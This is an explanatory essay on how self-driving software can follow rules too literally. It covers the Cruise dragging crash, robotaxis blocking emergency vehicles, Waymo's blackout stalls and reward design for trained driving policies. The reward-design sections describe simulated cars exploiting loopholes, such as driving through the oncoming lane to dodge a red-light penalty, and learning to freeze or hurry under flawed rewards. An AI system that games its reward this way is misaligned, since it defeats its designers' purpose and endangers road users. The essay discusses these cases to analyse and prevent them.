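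The software was wrong about the woman's position and the edge of the lane. Under the test in the first section, a pure case of following a rule too literally requires the car to perceive its surroundings accurately, so this was not one. Exponent considers the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault.

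The rule was also at fault. When the software chose its response to a collision, it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, including objects it couldn't identify. So it had already allowed for the possibility that the car had hit someone, but it got the person's position wrong. Pulling away after a side impact with a person would be risky even if the software had the position right, because the person could fall under a wheel or get their clothing caught.

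A better rule would keep the car still after any contact with something that might be a person until a human had checked that nobody was in its way or underneath it. The car already had enough information to follow this rule. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but by then the car was moving. Fortune (2024) also reports that it had begun to pull over before the first video reached them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely, though it would not have prevented the first impact.

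The people checking can make mistakes too. Cruise's remote assistance centre described this crash as a minor collision, so someone there might have allowed the car to move. But a stationary car would not have dragged the woman while they were deciding. When emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move so readily because people had criticised earlier cars for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, a rule meant to keep cars from blocking traffic caused a worse injury in a case its designers had not planned for.

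Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driverless systems in November 2023. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over 5 million miles when the October crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash over that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate, so the crash is weak evidence for the higher rate. Over 100 million miles, the distance Waymo said it had passed by December 2025, a fleet with this fault would have between one and ten such collisions on average.

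Cruise said the car would have stayed still with its software update. It did not explain whether the update improved how the car locates an impact or changed how it responds to one, so it is unclear how much of the problem was the rule. In its notice acknowledging the recall, NHTSA listed the consequence as additional movement, which can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

Officials had trouble learning about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about it before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. At those briefings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video, sometimes over a failing internet connection, and did not mention the dragging. The firm said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the briefings.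 According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had ceased business operations by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

### Stops that block fire engines and ambulances

The stops Cruise had faced criticism for were a real problem. In April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire moved into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked rubbish truck and met an empty Cruise car coming the other way. The car stopped and stayed there. Wired reported that the fire engine got through only after the rubbish truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. Cruise replied that its car had yielded correctly and that the fire engine could move again after about 25 seconds.

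Both accounts can be true. Drivers yield to a fire engine by stopping so that it can get past, but this one needed the space where the car had stopped, so the car followed the rule about yielding without serving its purpose. A human driver would probably have reversed.

For most emergency calls, a 25-second delay would make no difference. But for someone in cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points for every minute without defibrillation, so the delay could reduce that chance by 3 or 4 percentage points.

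San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators that by August 2023 her department had counted 55 incidents that year in which self-driving cars interfered with its work. Later that month, two stopped Cruise cars were in the way of an ambulance crew treating someone critically injured in a road collision. The patient died in hospital, and a department report said the delay had contributed to the poor outcome. Cruise disputed this, saying that one of its cars had left promptly and that the ambulance had room to pass the other.

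Cruise also said that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the city in the first seven months of 2023. The 55 incidents amount to about one per 3,000 encounters. This rate is rough because the fire department's count included Waymo's cars, and an encounter might be only an ambulance passing on the other side of the road. Neither figure comes with a count for human drivers, who also get in the way of fire engines.

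Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, counts a blocked fire engine as a safety incident even when nobody is hurt. He is particularly concerned about cars that reduce their own risk by imposing it on other people. A car that stops in its lane is less likely to crash, but the person harmed may be a patient several streets away, whose injury will not appear in the car's crash record.

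### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Stopping to wait for help is a bigger problem when many cars do it at once. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach. The company blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network its remote staff used. A much larger failure followed two years later.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Some Waymo cars pulled over with their hazard lights on, and others stopped where they were, blocking intersections, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). A resident told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

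The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but their requests for confirmation from remote staff piled up, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

A simple model shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer $\mu$ requests a minute and the cars send $\lambda$. While $\lambda$ is smaller, staff keep up. Once it is larger, the backlog grows by $\lambda - \mu$ every minute, and a request sent after $t$ minutes has to wait about

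$$W = \frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

If staff can answer 10 requests a minute, the waits after one hour are as follows.

| Requests per minute | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|
| 8 | Little or none |
| 12 | 12 minutes |
| 15 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 1 hour |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that works in a small power cut can fail badly in one only slightly larger. The model probably understates the problem, because waiting cars block the road, and the cars stuck behind them may need help too. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some Waymos were blocking others. He suggests staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

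Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith listed other possible causes. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless connection, or the cars' software might have rejected everything the remote staff suggested. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also have caused longer delays than a staff shortage would. The backlog Waymo later described is compatible with this last explanation.

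Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is good evidence that the four-way-stop rule usually worked. But the company did not say how many requests its staff received, how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so outsiders can't work out a failure rate.

Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews, which more than 25,000 people had already taken. Better information should reduce the number of requests, but it doesn't necessarily change what a car does when nobody answers one, which was the more serious weakness. A car could wait, say, 20 seconds for an answer and then cross as it would at any four-way stop, or pull over if it still could not tell whether crossing was safe.

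Smith argues that this behaviour also affects how a car should be classified. A level 4 car on SAE's scale must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for an answer, which no human driver would do, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over.

Three Waymos later stopped side by side at a broken signal in Atlanta, which suggests that overload was not the whole problem. One faulty signal should not have overloaded the remote staff unless they were already busy with something else.

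### When stopping is the least bad default

Despite these failures, stopping is usually a sensible default. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and it doesn't need working sensors to stay where it is. Moving is also riskier for a car that has lost its cameras or just been in a collision, because its information is less reliable.

The defence is weaker when the stop itself is dangerous. After a stop, moving off is better than waiting only if

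$$p\,H < c\,T$$

where $p$ is the chance that moving would injure someone, $H$ is the harm it would do, $c$ is the cost of each minute the car stands still, and $T$ is the number of minutes until a person can check. The table below assumes that the injury would count as $1 million and that the check takes two minutes. On the city street, the car delays 20 people, whose time counts at the federal rate of $26.44 an hour. On the motorway, each minute brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 million crash. The ambulance is carrying a patient whose risk of death rises by one percentage point a minute, with a death valued at $9.1 million.

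| Where the car has stopped | Cost of waiting two minutes | Move only if the chance of injury is below |
|---|---|---|
| City street | $18 | 1 in 57,000 |
| Motorway lane | $10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| In front of an ambulance | $182,000 | 18 in 100 |

Money is a poor measure of harm, as earlier sections showed, but these costs are so far apart that changing the prices would not easily change which is larger. After a car hits something that could be a person, no reasonable estimate of the chance of injury is below 1 in 57,000, so the Cruise car should have waited. A Waymo at a dark traffic light had hit nothing and could watch the junction for as long as necessary, so its chance of injuring someone by crossing carefully may have been low enough to justify going, especially with an ambulance behind it. A rule that makes a car stop and ask in both situations will get one of them wrong.

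To test whether stopping is the least bad default, researchers would need a record of every such stop, including those that did not end in a crash. The record should give the reason for each stop, where it happened, how long it lasted and who was waiting behind. Fire departments could check it against their own response times. Researchers could then compare cars that stopped in their lane with cars that pulled over on similar streets, and compare both with human-driven vehicles that had broken down.

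The new UN rules will produce some of this information, because manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their cars perform (UN News, 2026), but they may not cover the most useful cases. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal to revise the draft, notes that a manufacturer would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a manufacturer would not have to report a car that stopped across the exit of a fire station.

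## What trained driving software learns from a crash penalty

The rules in the earlier sections apply while a car is on the road, but some driving software learns from a scoring rule beforehand, through a method called reinforcement learning. A neural network drives a simulated car, at first almost at random. Every fraction of a second, the training program adds or subtracts points according to a reward function, which might add points for getting closer to the destination and subtract them for a crash. The program then adjusts the network to make the actions that led to higher totals more likely. After millions or billions of these steps, the network becomes a policy, which picks an action for each situation the car meets. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so a badly written one can cause the same problems.

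In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed the reward functions in 19 published studies. They examined ten of the studies in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information, because only one of the ten fully described the task its software had to learn. They devised eight sanity checks for reward functions, and most of the functions failed the first three.

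### Rewarding a method instead of a result

The first check is whether any rewards encourage a particular way of driving instead of measuring the result. Researchers add these rewards, a practice called reward shaping, because a car that earns points only on arrival may practise for a very long time before it earns any. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 studies. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight at all times.

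Each of these is a proxy for good driving and can lead to bad driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one study using a racing game, the researchers admitted that their car didn't take the best line, partly because its reward function encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track.

Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the studies that used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee. The practice has continued, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists distance from the lane centre among the most common rewards, along with speed control and collision penalties.

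Rewarding the result is also difficult. Suppose a driverless taxi earns one point for a complete trip and a proportional fraction for a partial one. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway averages half a point, as does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi, but both earn the same average reward.

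Other checks look for outcomes that the function leaves out, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice. For instance, a function that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second trip. Nine of the ten functions could score both trips, and seven of those nine scored the trip with the crash higher. In those seven, what the car gains by driving halfway outweighs the penalty for crashing.

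The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash scores −100, staying parked scores 0 and arriving safely scores +10. If a share $q$ of trips ends in a crash, the average score per trip is

$$10(1-q) - 100q$$

This is above zero when $q$ is below 10/110, or 1 in 11, so a car that crashed on one trip in 12 would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

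The smaller penalty makes the car reckless, but raising it to −10,000 lowers the limit to 1 crash in 1,001 trips. A car that crashes once in 500 trips then averages 9.98 − 20 = −10.02 per trip, so it scores higher by never leaving, which makes it useless.

Knox and colleagues convert these limits into kilometres per crash by assuming that a crash happens halfway through a trip. The table shows the same conversion for 10-kilometre trips.

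| Crash penalty | Driving beats parking if the car crashes less than | Distance per crash at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 11 trips | 105 km |
| 10,000 | Once in 1,001 trips | About 10,000 km |
| 829,000 | Once in 82,901 trips | About 829,000 km |

The last row matches an estimate for US drivers, who travel about 829,000 kilometres for each crash that the police record. To demand that standard, an engineer would have to set the crash penalty at about 83,000 times the reward for a trip. By that standard, a penalty of 10,000 isn't unreasonable, since a car that crashes every 5,000 kilometres should probably stay parked.

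None of the nine functions came close to the human standard. Seven had no limit, since they scored driving above parking even when a crash was certain. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score higher than a parked one. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, so the comparison is rough, but the estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion. They exclude the racing game from this criticism, because nobody meant its car for real roads.

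### What a low penalty does to driving

A car trained with a lenient reward function may crash less often than the limit allows. Even with a penalty of 100, replacing a crash with a safe arrival gains 110 points, so training will remove any crash that is easy to avoid. The low penalty matters when avoiding a crash means losing points elsewhere. Suppose the car loses half a point for the time it spends waiting for a bigger gap at a junction. With a penalty of 100, it scores better on average by pulling out immediately if that adds less than a 1 in 220 chance of a crash. With a penalty of 10,000, the added chance would have to be below about 1 in 20,000.

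Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained cars with an especially simple reward function: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They used self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive every vehicle in the simulation. If a crash ends the trip, driving earns more reward on average than staying put, even when almost half of all trips end in a collision or off the road. The trained cars did far better than that, and when the researchers put one among replays of recorded traffic, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes.

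But the cars drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. Reinforcement learning usually counts later points for less than earlier ones, which rewards hurrying. In this reward function, only the risk of a crash discouraged it.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) provide more direct evidence in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, because they gave each car a randomly chosen penalty. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but above about a quarter of the maximum, a larger penalty made no difference. About half of the collisions between vehicles involved a car from the tenth of the fleet with the lowest collision penalties. The other car's penalty made little difference, perhaps because one driver has a limited ability to avoid a crash.

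Penalties in recent research can still be low. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these figures alone, driving scores better on average than staying parked until about 71% of trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or 62.5% in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The reward function also includes speed and progress, so these thresholds aren't exact, and a separate limit on risk could make a car much safer than they suggest.

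*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. Cars can continue after a collision, so one that hits something once and then arrives scores 0.25. Even a car that collided once on every trip would therefore score better by driving than by staying put.

### Penalties that stop a car from learning

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A new policy crashes so often that a heavy penalty can teach it to stop moving before it has learned to drive. Suppose it crashes on half its trips. Even with the modest penalty of 100, driving averages −45 points, while staying parked scores 0. The penalty would have to be below 10 for driving to score better than parking.

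Knox and colleagues consider this a training problem, which shouldn't determine how much a crash matters. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty as the car improves. If arriving earns 10 points, a car that crashes on one trip in 20 will keep driving under any penalty below 190, and one that crashes on one trip in 2,000 will keep driving under any penalty below 19,990. Once the penalty reaches its full value, the earlier, lower penalties no longer affect which policy is best. Knox and colleagues didn't test these suggestions, and left it to later research to show that a car can learn from a suitably strict reward function.

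Simulated cars have failed in this way. *DriveMind* (2025) includes a comparison system that loses a point for a collision and can't gain any points. Like the car that never leaves the driveway, it learned to stay at close to zero speed. Since it had nothing to gain by driving, a smaller penalty would not have helped.

A car rewarded for moving can still learn to drive too cautiously. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that earned points for every second it kept moving, at any speed. It learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative, since crawling earned as much as driving normally. The researchers switched to a reward for high speed and added one for using the rightmost lane, because without it the car kept switching between two safe lanes. The lane reward is the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues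 criticise. It stopped the lane switching, but it could also discourage the car from moving left to give a cyclist more room.

### Driving around a red light

The fourth sanity check is for loopholes, which are ways of scoring well that defeat the purpose of the reward. A well-known example is a car that earns points for progress and learns to drive in circles, collecting points forever without reaching its destination. Researchers often call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the software is at fault, when it is correctly maximising a flawed reward function.

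Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving studies, only milder ones like the racing car's tendency to stay in the middle of the track. One likely reason is that researchers catch the obvious loopholes by trial and error. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox's group had trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. This removes the faults that appear during those tests, but the adjusted rewards may still cause others that appear only on different roads or after longer training.

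In 2026, Sisask and colleagues found a more serious loophole while training driving software on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 kilometres of lanes. They want to use the software on a real car in the city. Their simulation represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises any car that crosses it. Some cars learned to move into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and continue through the red light without a penalty.

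This is a clear case of literal rule-following by the first section's test. A higher penalty for crossing the line would not have changed the choice between waiting and driving around, because the car wasn't crossing the line. The reward function did penalize driving the wrong way, but even at its strongest setting that penalty was at most about a quarter of a point per second, compared with one point for crossing the line.

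The researchers discovered the loophole by examining 110 red-light violations by hand, after testing the software in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. About 16% involved the oncoming lane. The other 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined running a red light differently. In training, a car broke the rule only if part of it was over the line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes. A researcher who hadn't watched the recordings could easily have mistaken all 110 violations for the same fault.

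Sisask and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, an additional penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car uses. The loophole isn't inevitable. An earlier system called GIGAFLOW committed very few red-light violations in the same tests, even though its reward for traffic lights was, as far as they know, very similar.

The cars also ignored many stop signs, for a different reason. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers chose not to reward stopping. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The researchers later hid the stop lines from the software in 63 test scenes, and this changed how it yielded in only one. The software had apparently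 learned to avoid collisions by tracking other cars, without relying on the signs.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one version of its traffic-rule penalties made a car stop too early. When the researchers lowered the thresholds, the car could break the rule without any penalty, and it learned to do so.

The tests that researchers use to compare driving software apply different standards of good driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced GIGAFLOW, notes that one test, CARLA, penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Another test, nuPlan, ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running the light can improve a car's score. A team that tuned its software to nuPlan's score alone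 could end up teaching it to run red lights.

### Whether a trained car has any rules to take literally

Training had turned the penalty into a habit, so the trained car wasn't looking up a penalty when it drove around the red light. This partly supports the objection that, because a trained network contains no written rules, it can't follow rules literally.

A person wrote the penalty, and the training program applied it exactly as written. Sisask and colleagues' better policy was trained for the equivalent of 57 years of driving. That much training makes a gap in the rule easier to find than it would be for a planner that handles the same junction a few times. The fault is also harder to repair, because a trained network usually needs more training, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. With a planner, an engineer can add an exception to the rule and test it the same afternoon.

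The rule sometimes remains after training. GIGAFLOW's network takes its reward weights as input, so an operator can adjust them without retraining. If the operator lowers the weight on red lights, the car becomes more likely to run them.

The objection is stronger for failures caused by gaps in training, such as when the models in the first section continued towards a pedestrian. To tell such a gap from a badly written reward, Knox and colleagues suggest using the reward function to score the car's actual path and the same path with the bad behaviour removed. If the bad path scores higher, the reward function is at fault, and if it scores lower, the car probably hasn't learned enough.

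### Copying human drivers

Engineers could avoid writing a reward function by training a network to copy recordings of human drivers. In an early project at Carnegie Mellon University, a network learned to steer a vehicle from two minutes of a person's driving.

Goodall warns that trained driving software may learn how people behave instead of what they believe is right. His example is a driver who pushes a nearby vehicle into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision. People may well do this in a panic, but few would defend it afterwards. Copying such behavior is similar to following a rule too literally, where the rule is to do what people do.

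Ordinary recordings probably contain too few emergencies for this to be the main danger. The largest collection that Cornelisse and colleagues used for comparison holds 52 days of driving, or about 50,000 kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. US drivers would average 0.06 police-recorded crashes over that distance. They would have about two at the higher rate that another study found in San Francisco, which was one crash per 24,800 kilometres. A network can't learn much about self-protection from so few examples. It would copy everyday habits instead, such as rolling through stop signs. Goodall's concern would be more serious if engineers trained the network on recordings of crashes and near-crashes, as he suggests doing.

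Selfish driving is more likely to come from the reward function. In the self-play studies by Sisask, Cornelisse and their colleagues, a car loses points only for its own collisions. If it swerves and forces two other vehicles into each other, it loses no points, even though copies of the same network are driving them. If it pushes another car into oncoming traffic, it loses points for the first contact but not for what happens next. The software could therefore learn Goodall's manoeuvre without any human drivers in its training.

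*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more immediate weakness of copying. Recordings mostly show competent people driving in normal situations. A network that drifts slightly off course ends up in a position no recording covers, where it makes a larger error and drifts further. More recordings of the same kind don't necessarily fix this.

Cornelisse and colleagues combined the two methods. They first trained a small network to copy recorded driving, then used it to restrain a second network that learned by self-play. The second network's training minimised

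$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda D$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ falls as the car learns to earn more points, and $D$ measures how far its choices differ from those of the copying network in the same situations. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the human example pulls.

| Training | Human driving used | Scenes with a collision the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
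| Copying only | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human example | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a human example | 3 hours | 0.6% |

The collisions also became less severe. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% with it. With human data, the cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and yielded more at junctions. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8, so some of the improvement probably came from slowing down.

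In this study, copying people made the software more considerate, the opposite of what Goodall feared. His question remains open, though, because the scenes didn't test whom a car would endanger to save itself. The cars that copied people also left the road more often, in 1.2% to 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for self-play alone.

*SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving for the same purpose, and warns that software trained only to maximise its reward may behave unpredictably around people. Cars that practise only with copies of themselves may also learn to expect too much cooperation. In CARLA, Sisask and colleagues' car sometimes moved out to pass another vehicle, met oncoming traffic and stopped. The oncoming driver stopped too, and neither gave way. The freezing robot problem ends in a similar standstill, but because the planner expects too little cooperation.

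### How far the simulations carry over to real cars

All of these experiments took place in simulation. The best results came from GIGAFLOW, whose cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training and then averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, over three times the distance US drivers travel per police-recorded crash. But the same policy drove every vehicle in that test, with its settings adjusted to favour safety, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads.

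Other results are not good enough for traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues' scenes last nine seconds, so a collision in 0.6% of them amounts to one for every 25 minutes of driving. Many of these collisions were gentle bumps, and the recorded vehicles couldn't react to the car, but no company could let such software drive on the road by itself. Sisask and colleagues say their collision rates are too high for real use. Their software also receives the exact position of everything around it, which no real sensor can supply.

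Rowe and colleagues tried to close part of that gap with an end-to-end system, which turns camera images directly into a planned path. They first trained a simple "teacher" by self-play, with rewards for behavior such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A larger network then learned to produce the teacher's paths from images. In a realistic simulator, the larger network completed about half of each route on average, slightly more than the other systems tested. It never receives a reward itself, but it would presumably copy any loophole the teacher had found, and an engineer would then have to look for the cause in the teacher.

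Some companies use self-play for vehicles on real roads. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving software for trucks, says its software practises difficult encounters this way. A separate layer checks each path the trained network proposes for collisions and other basic safety requirements before the truck follows it. Goodall recommended a similar arrangement in 2014, with learned behaviour inside limits that people have written. The company's description is not independent evidence that the checks work. The checks would also have to cover more than collisions, since a car can drive around a red light through an empty oncoming lane without hitting anything.

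## Ways of writing crash rules that hold up under literal reading

Engineers, lawyers and ethicists have proposed four main remedies: leaving some facts out of the planning software's input, ranking the rules so that the car breaks the least important one when it has to break one, sharing risk among road users, and judging the car by the standard a court would apply to a driver. Each remedy prevents some of the failures described in the earlier sections, but each can also go wrong when software follows it literally.

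### Keeping personal facts out of the decision

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against each other, but accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. A 2021 German law made part of this binding. Under that law, a self-driving car must put human life above everything else, and if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal features.

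Putting life above property stops the car from injuring someone to avoid damage to a vehicle. The ban on using personal features stops it from choosing between people by sex or age.

The ban is less clear about helmets and safety ratings. Read literally, it doesn't cover them, because a helmet is something a person wears and a safety rating belongs to a car. The ban's purpose is harder to apply. If the aim is to count every life equally, a car that chooses to hit the helmeted rider seems to violate it, but the choice also reduces expected injuries, which the commission says may be justifiable.

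Lawmakers could close the gap by forbidding the planner to use any fact about how well a person would survive. But if the car followed that rule literally, it couldn't distinguish a pedestrian from a driver with a seat belt and an airbag, which hardly anyone wants. Forbidding only listed facts, such as helmets and safety ratings, would be safer, although someone would have to extend the list whenever new equipment appeared.

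The ban also needs a limit. A careful driver slows down near children because they may run into the road. A car that ignored age at all times would treat a six-year-old on the kerb like an adult. Engineers could let the planner use age to predict how someone will move, but not to decide how much an injury to that person matters. Even then, if the software predicts that a fit young pedestrian will probably jump clear, the planner may still choose the path towards that pedestrian because it has a lower predicted chance of collision.

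It is also hard to withhold a fact such as helmet use from a neural network that drives from camera images, because the helmet is visible in them. A regulator could test whether the helmet affects the planned path by comparing the network's output on pairs of scenes that differ only in the helmet.

### What the planner loses by not knowing

Ignoring these facts costs lives in some forced choices. Suppose the car must hit one of two people. One would die with probability $p$ and the other with probability $kp$, where $k$ is greater than 1. A planner that knows this always hits the first, which gives $p$ expected deaths. A planner that doesn't know hits each of them half the time, which gives

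$$\frac{p + kp}{2} = p\left(1 + \frac{k-1}{2}\right)$$

The table applies this to the official estimate for helmets and to the crash figures from Leonard Evans that Goodall quotes.

| Fact the planner ignores | Ratio of the two risks, $k$ | Extra expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.28 | 14% |
| Helmet | 1.59 | 29% |
| Whether a driver is drunk | 2 | 50% |
| Age, 70 or 20 | 3 | 100% |

If a bareheaded rider has a 50% chance of dying, ignoring helmets causes about nine extra deaths in every hundred such choices. That is a lot per choice, but the choices are probably very rare. A fleet that faced ten a year would cause about one more death a year, which seems acceptable to avoid targeting people who protect themselves.

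### Ranking the rules

A car can get stuck behind a fallen branch because of a rule it may not break, and withholding facts from it doesn't help. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for such cases, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that gives every possible course of events a violation score, starting at zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules ranked by priority, though some rules may be left unranked against each other. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranking rule that $y$ breaks more badly.

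When all the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only to break ties. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning. The planner can always choose a path, because even if every path breaks a rule, it can pick the one with the least serious violation.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. The car has four possible paths, and a 1 means the path breaks the rule.

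| Path | Don't get blocked | Stay in the lane | Keep clear of the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the lane boundary to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
| D: take a longer route across the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. The planner chooses B if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear, and C if the order is reversed. If nobody has ranked those two rules, the rulebook permits either path, and the manufacturer can decide. In Censi and colleagues' planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the order of the two rules likewise determined whether the car stayed in its lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle or crossed the boundary to leave more room.

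### When a ranked rule goes wrong

The car will follow each violation score as literally as it followed the old rule. For a limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues first suggest counting the time a car spends above the limit. Suppose the car has to gain 40 metres on a truck doing 40 km/h to overtake it. This takes 14.4 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 80 km/h, so if the car has to break the limit, driving at 80 gives the lower violation score. Their second version multiplies the time by the car's greatest speed above the limit. This gives 14.4 × 5 = 72 at 50 km/h and 3.6 × 35 = 126 at 80 km/h, so the planner picks 50.

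For unavoidable collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a score equal to the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. Minimizing this score makes the car brake as hard as it can, but it also favors hitting lighter people. A heavy car throws a person forward at roughly its own speed, so the energy transferred is about half the person's mass times the speed squared. At the same speed, a 25-kilogram child absorbs a third as much energy as a 75-kilogram adult, so a car minimizing this score would hit the child if it had to hit one of them. A score based on impact speed or the chance of serious injury would avoid this problem.

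The ranking itself can also cause harm. Another test fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by other drivers, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way. The difference in impact speed was probably small here, but under a strict ranking the planner would choose the collision that wasn't its fault however much faster the impact.

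In a rulebook, as in Gerdes and Thornton's order of priorities, tiny differences in a high-ranking score can keep lower rules from ever affecting the choice. One partial solution, used in the Zoe test, is to score clearance as the amount by which the car falls short of a set distance. Every path with enough room then scores exactly zero, and the next rule can decide between them. This is harder when the score is a probability, because hardly any path has a collision risk of exactly zero. Researchers are still working on rulebooks for uncertain outcomes, the subject of *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026).

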